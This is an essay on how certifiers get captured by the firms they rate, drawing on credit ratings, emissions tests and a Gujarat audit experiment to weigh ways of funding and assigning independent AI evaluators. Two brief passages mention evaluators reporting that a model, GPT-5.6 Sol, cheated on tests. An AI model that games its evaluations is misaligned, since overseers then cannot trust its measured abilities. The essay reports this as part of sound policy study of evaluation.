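Clients gain nothing by shopping for a favorable assessor when assessors agree. Skreta and Veldkamp apply this point to credit ratings. Bond issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s, apparently without much harm, so it is hard to blame the payment system alone for inflated ratings in the 2000s. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that the assets became more complex. When agencies rated simple bonds, their estimates were close together, and the highest was hardly better than the lowest. With complex securities, the estimates varied more, so it became worth shopping for the highest. AI models are more like the complex securities.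 METR got time horizons of 11 hours and more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs, depending on how it treated cheating. A developer free to choose between two evaluators with different rules on cheating could get a much better result even if both were honest.

### When rating inflation pays

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models both shopping for ratings and lying by rating agencies. In the model, an agency shows its rating of an investment to the issuer, the firm selling the investment. The issuer pays only if it decides to use the rating. Since no issuer pays for a bad rating, the agency inflates the rating whenever the fee exceeds its future profits multiplied by the chance of being caught.

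The fee depends on how many investors are naive, meaning they take ratings at face value. Suppose an investment pays 1 unless it defaults. Half of all investments are bad, and the bad ones default 40 per cent of the time. The agency's analysis is right nine times in ten. Investors who see no rating buy one unit each at 0.80. Naive investors who see a good rating buy two units each, at 0.96 per unit.

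If 90 per cent of investors are naive, a good rating raises the issuer's revenue from 0.80 to 1.73, even if nobody else invests. The agency can then charge up to 0.93. An agency that gives a good rating to an investment it believes is bad has a 36 per cent chance of being caught, because the investment must actually be bad and also default. If the agency's future profits are worth 2, lying costs it 0.72 on average, which is less than the 0.93 it can charge, so it inflates the rating. If only 60 per cent of investors are naive, a good rating is worth at most 0.35 and the agency tells the truth.

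The threshold between these two cases is 79 per cent. In a boom, when bad investments default only 20 per cent of the time, the threshold falls to 64 per cent because lies are discovered less often. Bolton and colleagues also expect investors to be more naive in booms. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, add that the value of a reputation also varies with fees, expectations about the future and competition for the analysts an agency needs to rate well.

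A good reputation may make a certifier more willing to inflate its ratings. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and it always inflates ratings once its reputation is good enough. An agency could therefore spend years earning investors' trust and then profit from that trust by inflating ratings. An AI evaluator that also worked for insurers, hospitals and governments would lose more from a damaged reputation than one that depended on two or three developers, and its past accuracy would be a better guide to its next report.

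### Credit ratings before 2008

The American market for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) met most of the conditions for capture. New subprime lending grew from $65 billion in 1995 to about $600 billion in 2006, and the profits of the rating agency Moody's tripled between 2002 and 2006. Bolton and colleagues report that 12 banks and other arrangers brought in 80 per cent of the business in a sample of subprime deals examined by the SEC, the American financial regulator. The agencies didn't have to check the underlying loans, and one analyst wrote in an email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". When one agency reviewed 45 loan files, it found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every one.

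According to the official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Mistaken ratings don't prove capture, however. The president of the rival agency Standard & Poor's told Congress that its historical data and assumptions had led it to underestimate how severe the crisis would be, and many people who didn't sell ratings made the same mistake about house prices.

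Evidence from inside the rating process is harder to explain as honest error. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities that bundle other debts and divide them into safer and riskier slices. They found that a leading rating agency had often made the triple-A slice larger than its own model allowed, with the largest adjustments for the deals that did worst in the model. Deals with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang calculate that the triple-A slices deserved an average rating of BBB.

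Important clients also seem to have got better treatment. He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that from 2004 to 2006 investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities later lost more value. Some investors, then, seem to have suspected favouritism and allowed for part of it. But according to Bolton and colleagues, a study of subprime securities by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery found that ratings were correlated with several signs of incentive problems, but found no systematic overall decline in standards.

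Competition did not obviously make credit ratings more reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a corporate bond market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the older agencies' ratings across industries. Where Fitch gained more business, the older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. Strausz's condition predicts this when certifiers have to share future profits.

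Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, though. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined this and found no effect of Fitch's share after controlling for other differences between industries. The well-known result for corporate bonds is therefore much less secure than people often assume.

### Vehicle tests and trust seals

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers choose the garage and most want to pass, while other people breathe much of the pollution. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose vehicle failed.

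These garages care about having a reputation for leniency because it brings in business. In an earlier study of Californian vehicle inspections, Hubbard (2002) found that motorists were about 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Competition gives paying customers more of what they want, which in this market is a pass.

When a certifier is lax, the firms it certifies can even be less trustworthy than those it doesn't. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) checked websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe against independent data on which sites sent spam or spread unwanted software. Among certified sites, 5.4 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the others. The seal probably appealed most to sites that visitors had reason to distrust, and TRUSTe checked too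 little to keep them out. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter procedures, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so selling seals to websites didn't have to lead to this result.

Such failures can take years to come to light. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out more than 1,000 promised yearly checks between 2006 and 2013. The company settled for $200,000.

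None of these studies assigned certifiers to clients at random, unlike the experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Garages with many competitors might serve different drivers, for example, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. But the emissions study also found that the garages under the most competitive pressure were the ones that lost customers whose cars had failed, which fits the explanation unusually well.

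### When reputation worked

Strausz considers proven cases of capture relatively rare, and certifiers in some markets seem to have resisted it. Covitz and Harrison (2003) used about 2,000 changes in corporate credit ratings to test whether Moody's and Standard & Poor's protected valuable clients. If the agencies had delayed bad news for these clients, the clients' bonds should have lost value well before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison found no sign of this in bond prices and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their own reputations.

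The same two agencies did much worse with mortgage securities a few years later, under the same payment system. One plausible reason is that a dozen arrangers dominated the subprime business, whereas thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so few of them matter much to an agency. Another is that investors could check ratings of ordinary bonds against decades of defaults, but the mortgage securities were too new to have a record.

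A new certifier can also gain business by being strict. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied Standard & Poor's entry into the market for rating American insurance companies, where A.M. Best was long established. Standard & Poor's required an insurer to be stronger than A.M. Best did for a similar grade, and better-than-average insurers bought its rating to set themselves apart. This is the opposite of what happened in the garages. A demanding grade was worth paying for because an insurer's strength matters to its policyholders.

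Clients may also leave a certifier whose failure becomes public. Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal doesn't isolate the effect of lost trust, because the firm was also facing criminal charges. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found a clearer case in Japan, where lawsuits against auditors played almost no role. In 2006 the regulator suspended the accounting firm ChuoAoyama for two months because it had approved fraudulent accounts at the cosmetics company Kanebo. About a quarter of ChuoAoyama's clients then left, especially larger firms and those with more opportunities to grow. But they left after an official investigation and penalty had made the failure impossible to ignore. The certifier in the medicines model would face less pressure if nobody could investigate it.

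### A leaderboard and a mathematics benchmark

One case from 2025 shows how these pressures affect AI evaluation. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to publish a ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few developers could privately test many unreleased variants on the site and then publish only the score they liked. It counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4.

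Chance alone could produce a substantial gain from so many attempts. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, their scores differed by 17 points. If the random error in a score had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants would average 20 points too high. Meta's variants weren't identical, so part of its advantage may have been real, because testing can identify the version that people like best. Some of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument.

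Meta also promoted a different model from the one it released. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had adapted for conversation, ranked second on LMArena with a score of 1417. When LMArena added the version that anyone could download, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves, and tightened its rules on reproducible results.

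LMArena was less willing to change its private testing. It disputed parts of *The Leaderboard Illusion* and argued that any developer could submit as many variants as it wanted. It rejected the proposal to publish the scores of unreleased models, saying that outsiders couldn't test them, but was open to changing how it chose models for comparison. Its objection to publishing the scores is reasonable, but it could still publish the number of variants each developer had tried.

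The other case is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known, because Epoch's contract had prevented it from telling them. One of Epoch's leaders admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

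OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. There is no good evidence that it broke this promise. Even without training on the problems, a developer that can see them may learn which skills to work on, and OpenAI's competitors didn't have that opportunity.

Epoch then published the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and Epoch prepared a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own tests and measured a score of about 10 per cent. It pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set-up or an earlier selection of problems, and the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the December figure was false, but Epoch was willing to publish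 it even though it was awkward for the company that had paid for the benchmark.

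## Who should choose and pay the certifier

Who selects a certifier often matters more than who pays it. Stopping clients from paying is the obvious remedy for certifiers that favour them, but the clients may still choose which certifier they use.

Suppose ten developers each need a certificate, and two certifiers each charge $100,000 for one. The strict certifier fails four models in ten and the lenient one fails one in ten. If the developers choose, all ten go to the lenient certifier, which earns $1 million. The result would be the same if a public fund paid but the developers still chose. If a lottery assigned the certifiers instead, each would earn $500,000 on average however many models it failed, even if the developers paid.

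Even when someone else assigns the certifier, a developer that pays it can put pressure on it by haggling over the fee, paying late or hinting at a consulting contract. The table shows the usual combinations of who chooses and who pays. Insurers could also choose the certifier, since they pay claims when something goes wrong.

| Who pays | Who usually selects | What the certifier fears losing | Main cost or weakness |
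|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Repeat business | Cheap to run, but rewards leniency |
| Customer | Customer | Subscribers or clients | Each customer hopes another will pay |
| Pooled industry levy | The fund | Its place on the fund's list | Needs an administrator and a way to make companies contribute |
| Government | Government | Its budget and political support | Taxpayers' money, and possibly political pressure |
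| Philanthropy | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors' support and developers' cooperation | Gifts can stop at any time |

Customers have trouble paying for a test because its benefit is spread across all of them. If a report on the medicines model costs $100,000 and is worth $5,000 to each of 200 hospitals, it is worth $1 million to them together, but no hospital would buy it alone.

### The Gujarat experiment

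The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who misreported could lose their licence. Yet plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about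 $800. Duflo and colleagues infer that some auditors skipped some of the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
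- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where the auditors had no reason to expect a check. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the legal maximum, and the dust readings come from the plants' boiler chimneys.

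| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of dust readings broke the limit, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did.

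Some plants may have cleaned up for the day of the audit, which would make an honest reading look false, but plants in both groups knew when the auditor was coming. About three in ten plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for differences between the plants that reported and those that didn't, the fall was 19 points instead of 23.

The evidence suggests that the reform worked by changing auditors' incentives, not simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one.

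### From honest reports to cleaner water

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because those plants had a record of violations and their other readings were high too.

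The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up, but most of the others changed little. This is probably because the regulator mainly punished the worst violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator closed plants, cut off their electricity or threatened to do so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

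The researchers also tested whether the regulator could get the same result by inspecting more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), their report for policymakers, describes how they raised government inspections from two to four a year at randomly chosen plants. The inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. Government certifiers may avoid the conflict of interest and still achieve little if nobody acts on what they find.

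The audit reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual changes, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors might have become honest because plants could no longer dismiss them, because someone was checking their work, or because the job now paid nearly twice as much and they wanted to keep it.

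Two comparisons give some clues about the effects of the reform's separate parts, though neither was randomized. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but only at plants in the reformed group. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that re-checks could happen there too.

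Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well alone. With a central pool but no random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. A randomly assigned auditor without an adequate fee could not afford to take the measurements, and one paid generously but never re-checked could easily keep the fee without doing the work. If a government adopted only the cheapest part for AI, this experiment would not be evidence that it would work.

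### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and several dozen audit firms that did much the same work. In AI, a handful of developers build the most advanced models, and few organisations can test them. SecureBio specialises in biology and other teams test hacking, so lots have to be drawn within each field. If a field has three qualified evaluators, a developer will be assigned each of them about once in every three launches. The developer can't dismiss them, but it can still offer their staff jobs or be slow to answer their questions.

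New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where learning about a new client is costly, as in financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor for longer than a year.

One advantage of a small market is that re-checks are affordable. Suppose again that a captured certifier finds 30 wrong doses in 2,000 answers and reports 3. A second team then tests the model on 400 new questions. It should find about six wrong doses if the true error rate is 1.5 per cent, and fewer than one if it is the 0.15 per cent the certifier reported. If the team accuses the certifier whenever it finds three or more, it will catch 94 per cent of such lies and wrongly accuse about 2 per cent of honest certifiers.

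If one certificate in five is re-checked, as in Gujarat, a certifier that lies has a 19 per cent chance of being caught. If it would then lose future work worth ten years' profit, its expected loss is about two years' profit, which is less than the six years' profit it would gain from the best bribe in the earlier example. If the second team re-checks every certificate, the expected loss rises to more than nine years' profit and the certifier refuses the bribe. Re-checking every certificate would be manageable for a few dozen AI launches a year, though it would be a huge undertaking for 20,000 factories.

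This works for a count of wrong doses because another team can repeat the test. A judgement that a model "cannot" help a poisoner is much harder to re-check, since two honest teams may disagree about it.

### Why customers may learn less when they pay

Random assignment is complicated, and a simpler reform would be to forbid developers to pay for certification and let customers pay instead. But customers would then learn less from a missing certificate, as Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue in *Certification and Market Transparency*. When developers pay, the hospital can infer that an uncertified model is poor, because its developer could have applied for a certificate and didn't. If ordering tests is up to the hospital, the lack of a certificate is no evidence of the model's quality.

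Their theory has two levels of quality. Suppose a good medicines model is worth 1 to a hospital and costs 0.5 to build, while a poor one is worth 0.2 and costs nothing. Of 100 developers, 30 can build a good one. If all 100 sold models, the average would be worth 0.44, which is less than a good model costs to build, so without certificates the good developers would make a loss and stay away. A monopoly certifier can test models at no cost.

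If developers pay, the certifier charges 0.5. All 30 developers with good models buy a certificate and sell for 1, and hospitals correctly treat the other 70 models as poor and pay 0.2 for each.

If hospitals pay, the certifier charges 0.2 per test. Good developers ask 0.6 for their models, and 30 of the 70 poor developers ask the same, hoping that nobody checks. A model priced at 0.6 is therefore equally likely to be good or poor, and hospitals test two times in three. They don't test every time because poor developers would then stop asking 0.6, and testing would be a waste of money.

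| For every 100 models | Developers pay | Hospitals pay |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 30 | 40 |
| Poor models sold at the price of good ones | 0 | 10 |
| Models left unsold | 0 | 20 |
| Certifier's earnings | 15 | 8 |

The certifier also has a reason to keep hospitals unsure, because unsure hospitals order more tests. If it halved its fee to 0.1, the number of poor developers who pretend would fall from 30 to about 5, but its income would fall from 8 to less than 3.

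A subsidy can reverse the result. If a charity or government makes the tests free to hospitals, good developers can charge 1, and hospitals need to test only four in five of the models at that price to stop poor developers from pretending. That takes 24 tests, compared with 30 when developers pay, and nobody is misled. Stahl and Strausz see this as a case for consumer organisations such as Germany's Stiftung Warentest, which sells its findings to readers and receives public money. It used to order products from their makers, but began buying them in shops after it noticed that makers were tampering with them. An AI certifier could do the same by testing the medicines model through an ordinary hospital account.

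### If the certifier might lie

Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier is honest. They say customers should pay instead of sellers if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay, and there is some evidence that it is. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies from one agency paid by issuers and another paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

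Stahl and Strausz's best example is the car industry, where the supplier rather than the manufacturer orders about 80 per cent of tests on new parts. Certifiers there have good reason to be honest, because faulty parts will show up in use and a certifier that cheated would probably be found out. An AI certifier that cheated is much less likely to be found out.

Changing who pays the certifier wouldn't remove every temptation to corrupt the certification. Even if a hospital paid for the test, the developer of a poor model would still have a reason to bribe the certifier.

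The advantage that Stahl and Strausz identify comes from the developer's decision to apply for a certificate, so a scheme could keep that advantage while letting somebody else choose the certifier. Hospitals could still treat a missing certificate as bad news, unless the developer couldn't afford one. If the law required every developer to apply, hospitals would learn nothing from a developer's decision to apply, but they would also have no uncertified models whose quality they had to guess.

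### What a ban on success fees changes

After the 2008 crisis, regulators also tried to change how certifiers charge. They blamed fees that depended on the rating and proposed flat fees payable in advance. Pollrich and Strausz find that such a rule need not reduce a certifier's profit or the number of sales, because the certifier can compensate by publishing less information.

Suppose half of all models are worth 1 and half are worth nothing, and that a developer can again get 60 per cent of a model's value by keeping it for its own use. With a success fee, the certifier identifies every good model and charges 0.4 for a top mark and nothing for a fail. It earns 0.2 per model on average, and the developer of a good model keeps 0.6.

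Under a flat fee of 0.2, developers of worthless models would refuse to pay for an exact test. So the certifier announces that it will also give the top mark to a quarter of worthless models, chosen by lottery. One top mark in five then goes to a worthless model, and hospitals pay 0.8 for any model with the top mark. The developer of a good model still ends up with 0.6 after the fee. The developer of a worthless model has a one-in-four chance of receiving 0.8, which on average just covers the fee. The certifier earns 0.2 from every developer, as before.

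The hospital knows this certifier's rule and pays a fair price on average, so the certifier isn't lying. But a fifth of the top-marked models the hospital buys are worthless, and the discount doesn't compensate a patient who gets a wrong dose.

A regulator that fixes the fee should therefore also fix the minimum the certifier must publish. Pollrich and Strausz acknowledge that their result fails if the certifier can't adapt its disclosure rule. They also assume an honest certifier, so they leave out the main argument for flat fees, which is that they reduce the temptation to inflate ratings. If anything, their result supports that argument, because it suggests that a ban on success fees would do the market little harm as long as certificates stayed informative.

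### How AI evaluators are funded

None of these theories fully describes AI evaluation in 2026, because many evaluators don't charge the developer. METR's stated policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. It depends on donors, who committed about $17 million to it in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings philanthropists together to fund large projects.

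Donors can bias a certifier too. A foundation worried about AI catastrophes might be more willing to renew a grant if the certifier's report is alarming. Philanthropy is also unpredictable and too small to support a growing industry, though it has filled the funding gap so far, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025) in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*.

Commercial evaluators have different weaknesses. Large firms such as Booz Allen and Accenture have enough other income to afford losing one evaluation contract. But a firm that sells many services may also hope to sell them to the developer it is evaluating, and Arthur Andersen had this conflict of interest. Smaller evaluators may have no other income. Koivula and Tlaie add that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, and their staff may still own shares in a former employer and be unable to sell them yet.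 Other staff may hope to work for a company they are now testing.

The developer usually chooses the certifier, no matter who pays. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators itself, and the White House pledge leaves the choice to the companies. A non-profit that refuses fees removes the influence that comes from payment, but not the developer's power to choose the certifier.

### Whether free access works like a fee

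An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still lose income by displeasing one. Suppose a non-profit receives $6 million a year from donors and tests unreleased models from three developers. One developer is annoyed by a report and stops giving the non-profit access. If the donors were paying mainly for tests of unreleased models, they might cut their support by a third. The non-profit would then lose $2 million a year, the same as if it had lost a client who paid a third of its fees.

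If the donors had promised five years of funding whatever happened, the non-profit would lose no money, but it would still lose the work it exists to do. Its staff may care more about that than about the budget.

Computing credits are the easiest part of this dependence to remove, because an evaluator with enough money can buy its own computing. It can also buy access to a released model like any other customer. But to check a claim that a model cannot do something, it needs access to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. In that respect, a developer has more power over a non-profit evaluator than a client has over an accountant, who can look for other clients with similar books.

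Early access to a model is a poor bribe, however, because nobody at a non-profit gets rich from it, whereas the owner of a commercial certifier can keep a $1 million payment. A non-profit therefore seems less likely to lie outright than to make small concessions, such as softening its wording or agreeing to a test that is too short.

Evaluators have embarrassed developers, as METR did with its report on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and Apollo Research did by withholding its verdict on an Anthropic model. These cases show that evaluators don't always stay silent in exchange for access, but not how often they do, because readers never see the criticism that evaluators leave out.

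Excluding a critic also hurts a developer's reputation if the public notices. A company that has let METR test its last five models would have to explain why METR didn't test the sixth. This reputational risk protects well-known evaluators most and new ones hardly at all. An agreement that guarantees access for several years, and that the developer can't cancel because of a bad result, would protect both.

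### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay assessors in place of developers. Leading companies would pay into the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to show a record of relevant work and good security, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

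Each company would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large American corporation. They base the estimate on companies' total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so it is too high if much of that spending was not on general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computers would contribute very little, because the computers' owner does the capital spending. A levy on the computing power used for training, whether owned or rented, would be harder to avoid.

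The plan leaves companies some influence as long as contributions are voluntary. If five companies pay $50 million, $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, the largest supplies a third of the budget and can threaten to stop contributing. This threat is weaker than one aimed at a single evaluator, because the loss would be spread over everyone the fund pays, but it would still put pressure on the fund's managers. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

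Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Gujarat's old system had such a rule, but auditors still misreported 29 per cent of readings, because each plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation helps only if the fund picks the next assessor.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If each launch needed a thorough assessment costing $1 million and a re-check costing $250,000, forty launches a year would cost $50 million, a third of the budget in the example. Qualified people are scarcer. If only one organisation can test models on biological weapons knowledge, the fund cannot choose between testers, so it would have to spend some of its early money training a second team.

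## Licensing certifiers and making them answer for errors

A common fund could stop developers from choosing their own certifiers, but the people running it would still need to know which organisations are competent and what to do about one that issues a false certificate. A government can help by setting entry standards, so that a firm without a pharmacologist can't certify a medicines model, and by inspecting certifiers' work. It can also revoke a certifier's licence, let the hospital sue for damages, or require somebody to put up money in advance and forfeit it if the certificate proves wrong.

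Entry standards alone do little to prevent capture, because a captured certifier may still be competent. Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies had government certification when they gave triple-A ratings to bad mortgage securities.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the captured certifier that found 30 wrong doses and reported 3 did so to keep a client worth $300,000 in profit a year. If it expects to keep the client for five years, the lie earns it $1.5 million, ignoring interest. The certifier stays honest when

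chance of punishment × penalty ≥ value of the client kept.

Scholl's example of a weak penalty is the $745,000 fine on the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Even if a fine of that size were certain, the certifier would still gain $755,000 by lying. The table shows what would deter it from lying.

| Chance that a lie leads to punishment | Penalty needed, if immediate | Penalty needed, if ten years later |
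|---|---|---|
| 94% (every certificate re-checked) | $1.6 million | $4.1 million |
| 50% | $3 million | $7.8 million |
| 19% (one certificate in five re-checked) | $8 million | $21 million |
| 5% | $30 million | $78 million |

The last column assumes that the certifier discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. A ten-year delay is realistic. Scholl argues that the rating agencies could expect penalties only after a decade or so, and that these would never be large enough to threaten their survival.

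Many AI evaluators couldn't pay an $8 million fine. If a certifier owns only $4 million, a fine larger than that wouldn't deter it any more. A 19 per cent chance of losing everything costs it about $750,000 on average, half of what it gains by lying.

Losing its licence would cost the certifier more. If it earns $2 million a year from all its clients and values its future at ten years' profit, a 19 per cent chance of losing its licence carries an expected loss of $3.8 million, which is enough to stop it lying. This only works if the certifier believes the threat. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. If a certifier runs the only team that can test for biological weapons knowledge, and thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the regulator would follow through, its expected loss falls to about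 $1.25 million and lying becomes profitable again. The regulator might do better to threaten to suspend the certifier for one kind of claim or bar the people responsible, since it could do either without closing the certifier.

Heavy penalties also fall on honest certifiers, because a re-check sometimes wrongly finds that they lied. In the earlier example, that happened about 2 per cent of the time. If a regulator re-checks one certificate in five and fines offenders $8 million, an honest certifier loses an average of $32,000 per certificate. If the regulator re-checks every certificate and fines offenders $1.6 million, the average loss is the same, but a small certifier is much more likely to survive the fine. The best remedy is a second, independent re-check before any punishment. It would still confirm 88 per cent of lies and would cut the honest certifier's average loss to under $1,000.

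These sums work for wrong doses, which another team can count. But a certifier might report that it tried for four weeks to get a poison recipe out of a model and failed, and someone else might succeed a month later even if the certifier did nothing wrong. For such claims, a regulator should punish a certifier for reporting effort it never made, and should require it to keep records of its tests that prove the effort was real.

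### Suing the certifier

Lawsuits can raise the chance of detecting a certifier's errors as well as the penalty for them. Because damages go to the people who relied on the certificate, rather than to the state as fines do, those people have a reason to investigate it.

American courts have disagreed about who may sue a careless certifier. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for a careless audit, partly because any number of people might rely on an audit, though it allowed a claim for fraud. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* for negligence after she slipped in new shoes that carried the magazine's seal.

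A certifier that fears lawsuits can protect itself by putting less detail in its certificates. "Meets our standard" is much harder to prove false than "3 wrong doses in 2,000 answers". A legislature that makes certifiers liable should also specify what a certificate must contain.

### Private verifiers under licence

The proposal with the most political support is the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private certifier that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described one version in 2023. In what Hadfield calls "regulatory markets", the government decides which outcomes it wants and requires developers to pay licensed private regulators for oversight. The policy analyst Dean Ball compares his version to bank supervision, and a non-profit called Fathom has turned it into model legislation,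 according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

The government might require that fewer than one in 10,000 of the medicines model's answers contain a dangerous dose, and leave each IVO to work out how to test for this. An IVO that devised a faster or more revealing test could win clients, and one whose certified models kept missing the target would lose its licence.

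Supporters make a good case that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and can't write rules that keep up with it. A legislator drafting a test procedure in 2024 is unlikely to have thought to specify how a harness stores a model's hidden reasoning, yet the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort.

Fathom would also reward developers for taking part. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises a talk whose speaker proposed giving certified developers a rebuttable presumption in court, meaning that a judge would assume they had met a heightened standard of care unless the person suing showed otherwise.

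Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and cost. Speed may matter far more. In an earlier example, a month's delay to a large launch cost the developer about $40 million. At that rate, an IVO that takes four working days instead of 20 saves the developer roughly $30 million, so the difference in fees between IVOs hardly matters.

The government also can't rely on outcomes to expose a lax IVO when the harm is a rare disaster. Suppose it tolerates one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a model's use, and ten models are on the market. If every IVO does its job, there will be one catastrophe a century on average. If they are all ten times too lax, there will be one a decade, and most officials will have changed jobs before the first. Wrong doses are common enough for outcomes to be useful evidence, but for catastrophic risks the government has to examine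 how the IVO did its work.

Assigning IVOs at random would stop developers from picking the quickest one. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is meant to improve the science of testing. This seems too pessimistic, because the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random and still paid the most accurate ones more. A government could give more assignments to IVOs whose results another team can reproduce, so that they compete on accuracy rather than for clients.

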